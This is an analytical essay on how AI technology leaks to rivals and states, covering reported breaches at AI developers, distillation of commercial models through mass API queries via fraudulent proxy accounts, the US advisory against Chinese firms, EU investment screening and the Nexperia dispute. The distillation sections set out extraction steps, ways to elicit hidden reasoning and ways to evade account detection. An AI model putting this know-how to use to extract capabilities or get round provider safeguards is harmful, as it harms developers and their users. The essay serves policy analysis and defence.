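Security vendors can count only the break-ins they detect. Google Threat Intelligence Group says the findings in its May edition draw on break-ins investigated by Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, on activity in Google's Gemini models and on the group's own research. CrowdStrike likewise relies on its own intelligence and customers. North American firms suffered 45 per cent of the interactive intrusions it recorded against the sector, which may partly reflect where it does business. A European chip company that hires neither firm may not appear in either count, and the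 most careful hackers will not appear at all. Both companies also sell protection against the threats they describe. Their figures support the claim that Chinese groups are prominent among the state hackers American vendors detect, but can't show how likely it is that Chinese groups were behind a particular unexplained theft.

### Intrusions at AI developers

The best-known theft from a leading AI developer happened at OpenAI in early 2023. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered the company's internal messaging system and taken details about its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI told its staff and board, but not the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

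Even without model weights, such a forum could be very useful to a competitor, since engineers tend to use messages to discuss training methods that can be explained briefly. OpenAI's judgement that no state was involved may have been right, but for more than a year nobody outside the company could check it.

In October 2024 OpenAI reported that SweetSpecter, a group it suspected of being based in China, had tried to break in by emailing employees at their work and personal addresses. The senders posed as ChatGPT users who needed help and attached a malicious file. OpenAI said its security systems had stopped the messages before they reached the work inboxes, and it reported no theft. In May 2024 the security company Proofpoint had described a campaign by the same group against fewer than ten people, all apparently connected to one leading American AI organisation. Neither company showed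 that the Chinese government had ordered the emails, and Beijing denies sponsoring hacking.

Microsoft said in January 2024 that the group from Russia's SVR behind the SolarWinds attack had read the emails of senior managers and security staff. Two months later it added that the hackers had used what they found to get into some of its source code repositories. It did not report that they had taken any model weights. Microsoft also hosts other AI developers' models in its data centres, so the security staff's emails may have been a more serious loss than the code.

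Suppliers have also been a weak point. In spring 2026 Mercor, which hires experts to write training data for AI developers, confirmed that it was among the victims of an attack on LiteLLM, a free component that connects programs to AI models. Security researchers blamed a criminal group, TeamPCP, which Google calls UNC6780. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the group sells the access it steals to other criminals. An intelligence service could also buy such access through an intermediary, though no public evidence shows that one bought it from TeamPCP.

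### Has a state stolen a leading model's weights?

As of December 2026, there is no known public confirmation that any state has stolen the weights of a leading AI model. Extortionists stole a proprietary model from the healthcare organisation, but it was not a leading one and no state is known to have been involved. The Meta and Mistral leaks did not involve a break-in by a state. A state may still have stolen weights without anyone finding out, or without the victim admitting it.

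The absence of a confirmed case is some evidence that such thefts are not common, because a developer would have a good chance of noticing the transfer and would then probably have to tell many employees and government officials, any of whom might talk. It is much weaker evidence that there has never been one. UNC6508 went unnoticed for 26 months, and OpenAI's loss became public only because people told a newspaper. EU data-protection law requires companies to report breaches of personal data to the authorities, but the theft of model weights would not normally count as one. A government that obtained weights could run the model on its own computers without ever publishing anything that revealed the theft.

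Google's investigators offer a more ordinary reason why they saw no direct attacks in 2025. Distillation often makes a break-in unnecessary.

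## Copying a model through its answers

Distillation trains one model, called the student, on a great many answers from a capable model, called the teacher. It requires neither a stolen file nor an insider. Most distillation is legitimate. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost customers less, as Anthropic acknowledges in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model without permission.

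### From questions to a second model

The copier first chooses a skill, such as fixing bugs in computer programs, and collects or writes thousands of questions that require it. Software sends these questions to the teacher through an API, the connection a developer sells so that other companies' programs can use its model, and saves the answers. The copier then discards the bad answers, which it can identify by running programs to see whether they work, checking mathematical results against known solutions, or asking another model to score essays. Finally, it trains the student on the remaining questions and answers. The student can usually write fluently already, so it only has to learn the new skill.

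Chinese researchers have described these steps openly. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports on a November 2026 Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and official documents. In a 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had a smaller OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these to train Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method appeals because a team pays for a difficult answer once and can then train on it repeatedly.

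In its simplest form, the training minimises this quantity:

L(θ) = −(1/N) × Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ)

N is the number of questions, xᵢ is one of them, yᵢ is the teacher's answer to it, and θ stands for the student's weights. P is the probability that the student would give exactly that answer. L is the student's average error, and training adjusts θ to reduce it. A model writes one token at a time, so the logarithm for a whole answer is the sum of the logarithms for its tokens. If the student gives the teacher's next token a probability of 10 per cent, that token adds about 2.3 to the error, compared with about 0.1 at 90 per cent.

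Training the student does not require the teacher's weights, and the copier never obtains them. The student keeps its own weights and architecture and learns the skills shown in the teacher's answers. If the copier asks only about programming, the student learns little else. Google researchers who popularised the method in 2015 trained the student on the probability the teacher gave to every possible output, which conveys more than the answer alone. Companies that sell access to leading models disclose few of these probabilities or none, so a competitor has to work mostly from the text.

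Many leading models now reason at length before they answer, and their developers hide much of that reasoning, partly because it is good training material for other models. Anthropic says that DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude, Anthropic's model, to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. This written reasoning may not match how Claude reached the answer, but it would still show a student model how to work through a problem.

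A copier can also use the teacher model to grade the student's answers. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek got such scores by having Claude grade answers against a rubric. The formula above does not cover this method, because the student learns from Claude's scores and may never see an answer Claude wrote.

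Anthropic warns that models built this way are unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards. That is plausible, since models seldom refuse questions about programming, and a copy can't learn refusals that aren't in its training data. The copier can, however, add restrictions of its own. Anthropic also reports that DeepSeek had Claude write censorship-safe alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to teach its own models to steer conversations away from such subjects.

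### Anthropic's accusations

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the three companies allegedly bought access from proxy services that resell it. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic closed one account, another replaced it.

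Anthropic said it had identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, what other companies had seen on their own systems. It claimed to have traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers. It caught MiniMax before the company had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

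These claims are specific, and the accused companies are in a position to rebut them. But Anthropic described its evidence without publishing the records, so outsiders cannot check it. Anthropic also competes with all three companies and used its findings to argue for export controls on chips. The number of exchanges may mislead, because an exchange is not necessarily used as training data. American agencies later alleged that MiniMax also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for ordinary software work, and some of the 13 million exchanges may have been of that kind.

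OpenAI and Google made similar complaints the same month. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security, an American journal of law and policy. Google cited an operation that sent 100,000 queries to its Gemini models (Uren, 2026, *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*).

Anthropic made its largest accusation in June, when it alleged in a letter to two senators that Alibaba had held 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June through about 25,000 accounts. *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities* (Kundu, 2026) reports that the letter also alleged complicity by the Chinese government, but mentions no evidence for that charge. Alibaba did not respond when journalists asked it about similar accusations in September.

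The 28.8 million exchanges averaged about 26 a day for each account over the 45 days. Someone using Claude throughout a working day could easily send that many. A developer that examines accounts one at a time would therefore see little wrong with most of them, so it has to look for questions or behaviour that many accounts share.

### What the answers cost

Anthropic counted exchanges, not tokens, and did not reveal what the companies had paid, but an illustrative calculation gives a sense of scale. If each of the 16 million answers was 2,000 tokens long, or roughly 1,500 English words, and the price was $15 per million tokens, the copiers would have collected 32 billion tokens for $480,000. RAND cites a cost of $78 million for training GPT-4, so this would be about 0.6 per cent of that amount. On the same assumptions, DeepSeek's 150,000 answers would have cost $4,500.

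The true figure could be higher, because developers also charge for the questions, and a programming question may include many pages of code. If each question was 10,000 tokens long, at $3 per million tokens, the bill would double to $960,000. The figure could also be lower, because resellers often charge a fraction of the official price. The copier also has to pay for the computing to train the student, and Anthropic argues that distillation on this scale requires advanced chips.

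In the inequality from the first section, C is small for distillation. V is smaller than for stolen weights because the copier ends up with a weaker model than the original, though it can repeat the process with each new teacher model. The chance of identification is higher than for a skilled break-in because the victim receives every question. Distillation is attractive because S, the penalty, has so far usually been a closed account. In July the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions and blacklisting, which would raise S.

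### Washington takes up the complaint

The White House first adopted the developers' complaint as policy on 23 April 2026, in a memorandum signed by Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser. He accused foreign entities, "principally based in China", of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to distill American models on an industrial scale, but did not attribute the campaigns to the Chinese government. Kratsios also conceded that the resulting models do not fully replicate the originals, although they perform comparably on selected tests at lower cost, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026).

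Kratsios promised to share information with American developers, help them coordinate, work with them on good defensive practice and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. Uren found this underwhelming and compared it to the ineffective measures Washington had used during 20 years of Chinese theft of intellectual property. The State Department also told its diplomats to raise the matter with their host governments and sent a formal message to Beijing. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusations "pure slander".

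The most detailed accusation is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory dated 8 September from the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the American agency that defends civilian networks. The agencies allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and xAI's Grok since at least late 2024.

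The agencies list the American models each company allegedly distilled and what it wanted from them. Moonshot, for instance, allegedly used a large amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. The agencies say that when a developer blocked the companies, their software switched automatically to another route, such as a cloud provider or an intermediary that strips out identifying data. MiniMax allegedly also tried to convince Claude Code that it was a MiniMax product.

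None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Liu Chang, a Chinese embassy spokesperson, rejected the allegations and called them a deliberate attack on China's progress in AI.

### Testing the advisory

The agencies write that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". They do not allege that Beijing ordered or paid for the campaigns, and SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the agencies present no direct evidence of state direction.

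Even showing that Beijing knew about the campaigns adds little, because Washington had told it about them. The State Department sent its message in April, and American officials raised the subject with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July, according to the Straits Times article. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique. It said it was open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitment. If these campaigns were theft rather than ordinary commerce, Beijing has arguably tolerated theft since July at the latest.

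Chinese government documents encourage distillation. In January 2026 eight agencies published a policy for AI in manufacturing that supports it as a way to make models cheaper, but Reuters found no instruction to distil American ones. Chinese developers recently asked the industry ministry how to distinguish ordinary use of foreign models from organised collection of training data, according to one person familiar with the discussions. They would have less reason to ask if they were acting on the state's orders.

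The agencies' account of DeepSeek also contains dates that cannot be right. They write that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models. But the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, when at least eight of the twelve models did not yet exist.

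DeepSeek released improved versions of both models during 2025, and the agencies may have meant those and misdated the end of the collection. The accusation of distillation could still be true, but the error gives readers reason to be careful with dates in the advisory that they cannot check.

The agencies call DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. But the figure is for the original V3 of December 2024, when only some of the GPT-4 models on the list were available. The data probably did not cost much, since even the 32 billion tokens in the illustrative calculation would add less than a tenth to the figure. The earlier research and experiments, which the figure also left out, almost certainly cost far more than the data.

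The items on the list for Moonshot differ widely. One is gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away under a licence that permits almost any use, so training on its answers is hard to describe as malicious extraction.

The agencies' boldest claim is that distillation is the "critical core" of how the six companies develop AI. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Some months earlier, Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), which favours sanctions, had conceded that the public record did not show how central distillation was to any particular company.

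The amount of copied text isn't enough to judge how much it helped a model. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and 32 billion would be about 0.2 per cent of that. But most of a model's training text teaches it general language and knowledge. Developers then use much smaller sets of chosen examples to improve reasoning and programming, and a few billion tokens of excellent answers could make a large difference at that stage.

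An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Training the same model with and without answers from American models would directly test how much distillation helped. Only the Chinese developers could run that test on their own models, and they have little reason to publish the results.

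### Breach of contract or theft

OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its models' answers to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms forbid training a competing system without permission. A customer who violates these terms breaches a contract, which normally gives the developer the right to close the account and sue, but the breach alone is not theft. Reuters states that distillation is not illegal. Suing is also harder when the account belongs to a reseller or is registered under a false name.

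Copying a model through its answers may also be theft of a trade secret, depending on how the copier got them. A developer can hardly claim that an answer it sold to a customer is secret. Both American law and the EU's 2016 directive on trade secrets generally allow people to learn how a product works by studying it. But American law treats misrepresentation as an improper way to acquire a secret, and the directive does not extend this permission to anyone under a valid legal duty not to acquire the information. A developer's case is therefore strongest when the copier used false accounts to extract reasoning that the developer had hidden.

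The number of answers taken may matter too. In 2020 an American appeals court held that using a bot to collect millions of insurance quotes from a competitor's website could amount to misappropriating a trade secret, even though anyone could look up a single quote. A developer could make the same argument about 16 million answers.

American officials have been more careful about calling distillation theft than the agencies' tone suggests. In Chengdu they warned that some of the collection could amount to theft, and Bessent limited his threat to covert, industrial-scale distillation that "cross[es] the line into IP theft". Neither position treats distillation as theft in itself.

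China's Ministry of Commerce replied to the advisory on 9 September, calling the accusations baseless. It described distillation as a neutral and common technique and accused the United States of double standards, saying that American companies' own reports show they extensively distil Chinese models. It also complained that American developers impose unfair terms, including broad geographical restrictions. National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026) contains a full translation of the reply.

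The ministry is right that the technique is common. Its charge of double standards has some basis but is weaker. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that American developers build products on Chinese models. But these are open models, which their makers publish for others to use, whereas Anthropic sells Claude on terms that forbid distillation and does not sell it in China. The ministry named no American company that had distilled a Chinese model against its maker's wishes.

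American developers have a weaker case when they object to copying without consent than when they object to the use of false accounts. Artists, authors and media organisations are suing them for training models on copyrighted work without permission, as CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* points out. A developer that treats published text as free training material will struggle to explain why its own model's published answers are different.

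The Chinese company ByteDance, which owns TikTok, reportedly barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). It is not among the six companies in the advisory. If the report is accurate, Chinese developers had a choice, which is evidence against the ministry's description of distillation as ordinary practice and against any suggestion that Beijing required it.

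### Defences and honest users

The agencies recommend that developers verify customers' identities more strictly and watch for unnatural usage patterns. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* lists signs such as accounts that run around the clock, new subscriptions that reach their limit immediately, and groups of accounts that behave alike. Anthropic has already tightened its checks on educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups because copiers exploited those routes most often, though these customers are also the least able to cope with extra paperwork.

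Detection software will flag some honest users. Suppose a developer has ten million accounts, of which copiers control 25,000, and its software flags 95 per cent of the copiers' accounts and wrongly flags one per cent of the rest. It would flag 23,750 copiers' accounts and 99,750 honest ones, so about four in five flagged accounts would belong to innocent customers.

That matters because the agencies recommend that developers quietly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. A developer might shorten the reasoning, vary the style, or pass the questions to a less capable model. The secrecy is meant to stop copiers from noticing and switching accounts. The Next Web points out that an ordinary customer wrongly suspected of distilling would get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

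Secretly altering a model to stop copying probably fools honest customers more often than it fools copiers. The agencies say that the Chinese companies run elaborate quality checks to detect such countermeasures and switch to another route when they find one. A small business that uses a model to check contracts does not run such checks. The agencies want developers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators when they alter a model, but a researcher who has not registered as one could still unknowingly publish test results for the wrong model.

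Another recommendation, differential privacy, adds controlled random noise to a model's output, so that a copier learns less from each answer. The noise affects every user, and stronger protection makes answers less accurate, so it seems better suited to slowing extraction than to preventing it. Hiding a model's reasoning also affects ordinary customers, who could otherwise use it to find mistakes.

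Sharing information between companies burdens honest users least. It can also help expose a campaign that spreads its questions over several developers and cloud providers, which may be obvious only to someone who sees all of them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, has arranged some exchanges. According to Just Security's article, Bloomberg reported in April that these remained limited because the companies were unsure what competition law lets rivals tell each other. The article calls on the American authorities to publish guidance.

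In the EU, data-protection law also applies, because an internet address can count as personal data. Fraud prevention is a legitimate reason to process such data under that law, so a European cloud company could probably share the addresses of suspected resellers if it shared only what was strictly necessary. American developers may need the company's help because they cannot shut down a proxy service that operates from Europe.

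## Investment, takeovers and partnerships

A foreign state can also obtain AI technology with the owner's consent. Companies or funds it controls can buy a developer, take a small stake in it, form a joint venture with it, hire its engineers or pay for research at a university. None of this is theft in itself, and most foreign investors want a profit, not secrets. In the inequality from the first section, C is the price of the deal, but the buyer gets a business that it can resell. The penalty, S, is usually zero because the buyer has broken no law. Governments therefore depend on denial, mainly by reviewing deals before they close.

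### What each kind of deal transfers

A takeover can transfer all of a company's technology, because the new owner decides where the company keeps its designs, whom it employs and where it manufactures. The buyer's name may reveal little about who is behind it. In September 2017 President Trump stopped Canyon Bridge, an investment firm funded by the Chinese state, from buying the American chip designer Lattice. Later that month Canyon Bridge agreed to pay £550 million for Imagination Technologies, a British designer of graphics processors, and the British government did not block the sale. By 2020 Canyon Bridge had owned Imagination for more than two years and could have asked for any of its designs. That year China Reform, the state-owned company that had provided most of the money for the purchase, tried to appoint four directors to Imagination's board, but gave up after British members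 of parliament objected.

A minority stake can be enough to obtain a company's technology if it comes with the right to information. Venture investors often get regular reports from a start-up and a seat on its board, or permission to attend as an observer. A small stake becomes a security matter when the investor can see test results, training plans or source code, rather than just sales figures. Since 2020 the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of government departments, has been able to review a stake of any size in a company with critical technology if it gives a foreigner access to non-public technical information or a board or observer seat.

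In a joint venture the owner hands over technology deliberately, and the risk depends on what the partner does with it. In 2016 the American chip designer AMD formed joint ventures with a Chinese company, THATIC, and licensed processor designs to them for $293 million plus royalties. AMD said it had consulted the American government first and met no objection. In June 2019 the US Commerce Department put THATIC and the ventures on its Entity List because it linked them to supercomputers with military uses. Companies on the list cannot receive controlled American technology without a licence, so further transfers stopped, but the ventures were already selling processors based on the designs.

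Companies can also acquire a team without buying its employer. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, an American AI start-up, and paid the company about $650 million, largely for a licence to its models. The European Commission concluded that this amounted to a merger, but dropped the case when the Member States that had referred it withdrew their requests. A state-backed company could do the same to a European start-up. Investment screening would probably not apply, because the hirer is not buying influence over the start-up. Engineers are free to change jobs, so hiring them becomes a security matter only if they bring secrets with them or go to work on something that export law controls, such as weapons.

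Joint research rarely gives away secrets, because the partners usually plan to publish their results. It becomes a security matter when the partner works for a foreign military or intelligence service, or gains access to methods and equipment that the university does not make public. In 2022 a group of European news organisations led by the Dutch outlet Follow the Money counted nearly 3,000 papers that European researchers had written with colleagues at institutions linked to the Chinese military. The MI5 alert of September 2026 concerned the same problem.

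### How the EU reviews an incoming investment

The EU's economic security strategy of June 2023 listed technology leakage among the main risks, and a second paper followed in December 2025. Both rely partly on investment screening, a government's power to review, condition or block foreign purchases and stakes on security grounds. Regulation 2019/452 created the first system for Member States and the Commission to exchange information about particular deals, as BCLP's *Update to the EU FDI Screening Regulation* explains, but it did not require countries to screen investments. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1386* (2026) will replace it on 17 January 2028. Parliament approved the new text by 508 votes to 64, with 90 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Screening of foreign investments in the Union* (2026).

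Suppose a fund controlled by a Chinese province wants to buy 30 per cent of a Dutch company that develops a very large AI model. Under the revised regulation, the fund must file a request with the Dutch authorities, not the European Commission, and wait for their approval before completing the purchase. The Dutch authorities have 45 days for an initial review. Because a foreign government controls the fund, they must also notify the other 26 EU governments and the Commission within 15 days of the filing.

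Any other government may comment within 20 days of the notification if it thinks the deal is likely to harm its own security, or if it has relevant information. The Commission has 30 days to issue an opinion, which it may do if it sees a risk to more than one Member State or to an EU programme, and it can suggest conditions. The last of these deadlines falls 45 days after the filing. If another government asks the Dutch for more information, it has 15 days to comment from the day the answer arrives. If the Commission asks, it has 25 days from that day to issue its opinion.

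The Dutch government must wait for these deadlines, consider what it has received and hold a meeting if those who commented want one, but it makes the decision alone. If it finds a risk, it has to attach conditions that remove it, such as limits on the fund's voting rights or its access to sensitive technology. It may prohibit the deal only if nothing milder would work. It must explain any disagreement to those who objected, but they have no way under the regulation to overturn the decision. In 2025 Parliament wanted the Commission to be able to step in when governments disagreed, but the final text doesn't allow that. This is consistent with the treaty rule that leaves national security to each Member State.

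| | Regulation 2019/452 | Regulation 2026/1386 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to screen | None | Every Member State |
| Approval before a deal closes | Depends on national law | Required in listed sectors |
| Purchases through a foreign investor's EU subsidiary | Generally outside the rules | Inside the rules |
| First review | Depends on national law | 45 days at most |
| AI | One factor a government may consider | Approval required for some developers |
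| Final decision | Host country | Host country |

The rule on subsidiaries closes a gap, because a foreign company could otherwise buy through a subsidiary in another Member State. The duty to screen changes less now than it would have a few years ago. Croatia, Cyprus and Greece adopted screening laws in 2025, so all 27 Member States now have one, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Key Takeaways From The Commission’s Sixth Annual Report* (2026).

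The revised regulation requires approval for investment in two groups of AI companies. The first develops general-purpose models, or systems based on them, that are suitable for space or defence. The second develops general-purpose models "with systemic risk", or systems based on those. The EU's AI Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A company with a small model for reading X-rays is in neither group, so investment in it needs approval only if national law requires it, even if a foreign state badly wants the model. But the phrase "AI systems based on such models" could cover a tiny start-up that builds its product on one of OpenAI's leading models and has little of its own to steal.

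The regulation leaves two routes to AI technology open. It covers stakes that give an investor effective participation in management or control and excludes purely financial ones, but an investor who has no vote and receives technical reports does not fit neatly into either category. American law plainly covers such an investor. The second route is to open a new laboratory in Europe and recruit local engineers, which a foreign company can do without approval unless the host country requires it.

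### What screening stopped in 2025

The Commission published figures for 2025 in October 2026. National authorities handled 4,773 cases, 52 per cent more than the year before, although foreign takeovers of EU companies rose by only 4 per cent, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *FDI In Europe* (2026). The authorities formally screened 38 per cent of the cases. Of those that were concluded, they approved 87 per cent without conditions and 9 per cent with conditions, and prohibited about 1 per cent, while investors withdrew the rest.

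Probably about 160 deals at most were subject to conditions, and fewer than 20 were prohibited. Jones Day's *Beware Of FDI Screening* (2026) gives a figure of more than 430 deals with conditions, which seems to be 9 per cent of all 4,773 cases, but that percentage applies only to formally screened cases with a decision.

Governments notified 667 deals to the Commission, compared with 477 in 2024. The Commission closed 88 per cent of them within 15 days and issued an opinion on fewer than 2 per cent, or at most 13, according to *Έκθεση Κομισιόν*, an article in the Cypriot newspaper Politis. Chinese investors accounted for 7 per cent of the deals, or about 47, and American investors for 33 per cent.

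So few refusals could mean that most investors are harmless, that the riskiest ones no longer apply, or that authorities miss some of the risk. The totals don't show which of these is true. In 2025 the Dutch authority conducted 91 investigations and prohibited nothing, but it fined the parties to one deal for failing to report it, according to Mondaq's *BTI Annual Report 2025*. Mondaq's *Belgian FDI Screening In Year Three* (2026) reports that Belgium refused a deal for the first time in 2026, when it blocked a company with a Chinese parent from buying an offshore helicopter operator. Belgium did not publish its reasons.

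### Investment and research going abroad

Investment from the EU in other countries can also transfer technology. A European fund that backs a Chinese AI company may provide experienced managers, technical advice and introductions to customers. In January 2025 the Commission recommended that Member States review such investments in chips, AI and quantum technology, including deals going back to 2021. It asked them to report by 30 June 2026 on what they had done and any risks they had found, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Increased FDI scrutiny*. The Commission would then consider whether the EU needed to do more.

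The recommendation is not binding, and the regulation that the EU adopted the same June covers only inbound investment. By contrast, since January 2025 the US Treasury has banned Americans from making some investments in Chinese chips, quantum technology and AI, and required them to report others. The ban covers Chinese companies developing AI models that take more than 10²⁵ calculations to train, the same threshold as in the EU's AI Act. The American rules on AI mainly deny China expertise and money, and would not have prevented any of the thefts described in earlier sections.

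In its May 2024 recommendation on research security, which concerns universities, the Council asked governments to set up advisory services, research funders to require a risk assessment before paying for sensitive work with foreign partners, and universities to check who their partners are and who funds them. It covers partners from every country and does not name China, and the Council wanted research to stay "as open as possible, as closed as necessary". The recommendation too is voluntary, partly because universities in most Member States choose their own partners and staff.

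Checks of this kind should work well against an institute that openly belongs to a foreign army, but less well against a front for an intelligence agency, because a professor is no better able than anyone else to discover the connection. MI5 knew the purpose of the institute in its September alert and most universities probably did not, so a warning from an intelligence service is likely to help more than another form to fill in. The Dutch government wants to go beyond advice, and in 2025 it published a draft law to screen researchers before they work with sensitive technology.

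### Nexperia

The case of the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia shows what a government can do when a foreign buyer already owns a company. Nexperia makes simple chips such as diodes and transistors, which cars need in large numbers, and its products are not AI technology. NXP sold it to Chinese investors in 2017, and Wingtech, a Chinese electronics company, acquired it in 2019. Dutch investment screening applies retroactively only to deals made since September 2020, so the government could not use it to reopen either deal.

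On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, applied the Goods Availability Act to Nexperia. The 1952 law is meant to keep essential goods available in an emergency, and no government had ever invoked it, according to Dutch News' *Minister to brief parliament on “historic” takeover at Nexperia* (2025). Karremans's order let him block or reverse the company's decisions while normal production continued. The Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025) gave "serious governance shortcomings" as the reason. The ministry had considered other measures and judged this the only suitable and proportionate one, according to a parliamentary answer from its business policy department, the Directoraat-generaal Bedrijfsleven & Innovatie.

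Karremans was more specific with parliament. In answers published on Officiële Bekendmakingen, the government's official publications site, he said he had acted to stop the improper transfer of production, money, technology and knowledge. He blamed the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who also founded Wingtech. In a letter of 19 November, also published there, he wrote that Zhang's actions would soon have removed the company's front-end production, the stage that forms circuits on silicon wafers, from Europe. He based his public case on Zhang's conduct and did not need to show that Beijing had directed it. Wingtech's lawyers described Zhang as a businessman trying to guide the company through geopolitical trouble, and said the order had surprised Wingtech.

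Washington also played a part. It had put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024, and American officials warned the Dutch that they would probably take further steps if Zhang stayed, according to Jacobs's *Dutch government hands chipmaker Nexperia back to Chinese owner after political standoff*. The Dutch government denied that it had acted at American request. The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia* reports that the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's Enterprise Chamber, which hears company disputes, later found indications that Zhang had changed Nexperia's strategy without consulting colleagues because sanctions were coming.

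In October 2025 the same court suspended Zhang and placed the voting rights on Wingtech's shares under independent administration. These measures have outlasted the minister's order.

China responded within days by blocking exports from Nexperia's plant in Guangdong, where the company sends about 70 per cent of its European-made chips for packaging. Honda stopped making some cars, and Nissan cut production at two factories. Beijing lifted the block after Trump and Xi Jinping met at the end of October. The Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November, and its *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) called this a constructive step. The court's measures stayed in force, so Wingtech did not regain control of Nexperia, although some headlines said the Netherlands had handed the company back.

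Since then, Nexperia's headquarters has stopped sending wafers to the Chinese unit and accused it of ignoring instructions, while the unit has complained that it could not finish its products. In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered an investigation into how Nexperia had been run. In May Wingtech sued Nexperia companies and managers in China for 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion), and in August a court in Dongguan froze 2.14 billion yuan of assets. Nexperia's Dutch company is claiming $2 billion from Wingtech and others, alleging that they built a separate Chinese supply chain to compete with it, according to Infobae's *La china Wingtech rechaza dividir Nexperia* (2026). Wingtech rejects the claim.

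The managers whom the Dutch court appointed have proposed that Wingtech keep Nexperia's Chinese business and outside investors take a majority stake in the rest. Wingtech calls this expropriation. On 2 November 2026 the Dongguan court barred several Nexperia companies and managers from transferring shares or intellectual property. Nine days later the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its Chinese claims, with penalties of up to €300 million if it refused. Wingtech will appeal and says the ruling has no effect in China, according to *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that the managers are now looking for investors, although they deny planning to divide the company.

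The intervention probably kept production and expertise in Europe that would otherwise have moved. It could not recover what the Chinese unit already knew, and it disrupted European carmakers and their suppliers for weeks. Acting at the time of purchase is much less disruptive. In November 2022 Britain ordered Nexperia to sell most of a Welsh chip factory it had bought the year before, and China did not respond by cutting off chips. By 2025 European carmakers depended on chips from a factory that Wingtech controlled in China, so Beijing could retaliate by withholding them.

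### The cost to European AI firms

Critics of screening argue that European AI companies need foreign money more than they need protection. Training a leading model is expensive, and much of the venture capital that could pay for it is American. EU rules may not discriminate between non-EU countries, so an American fund that wants a say in how a company is run has to file the same papers as a Chinese one. Since American investors account for nearly five times as many notified deals as Chinese ones, most of the paperwork falls on investors whom few European governments suspect of stealing technology.

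Authorities refuse very few investors, so the main burdens are delay and legal fees. The Dutch authority took 37 days on average in 2025. A start-up that spends €2 million a month needs an extra €3 million to cover a 45-day wait before it can close a funding round. That is a nuisance for a company raising €500 million but could bankrupt one raising €5 million. The Dutch authority extended the deadline in nine cases, by up to six months.

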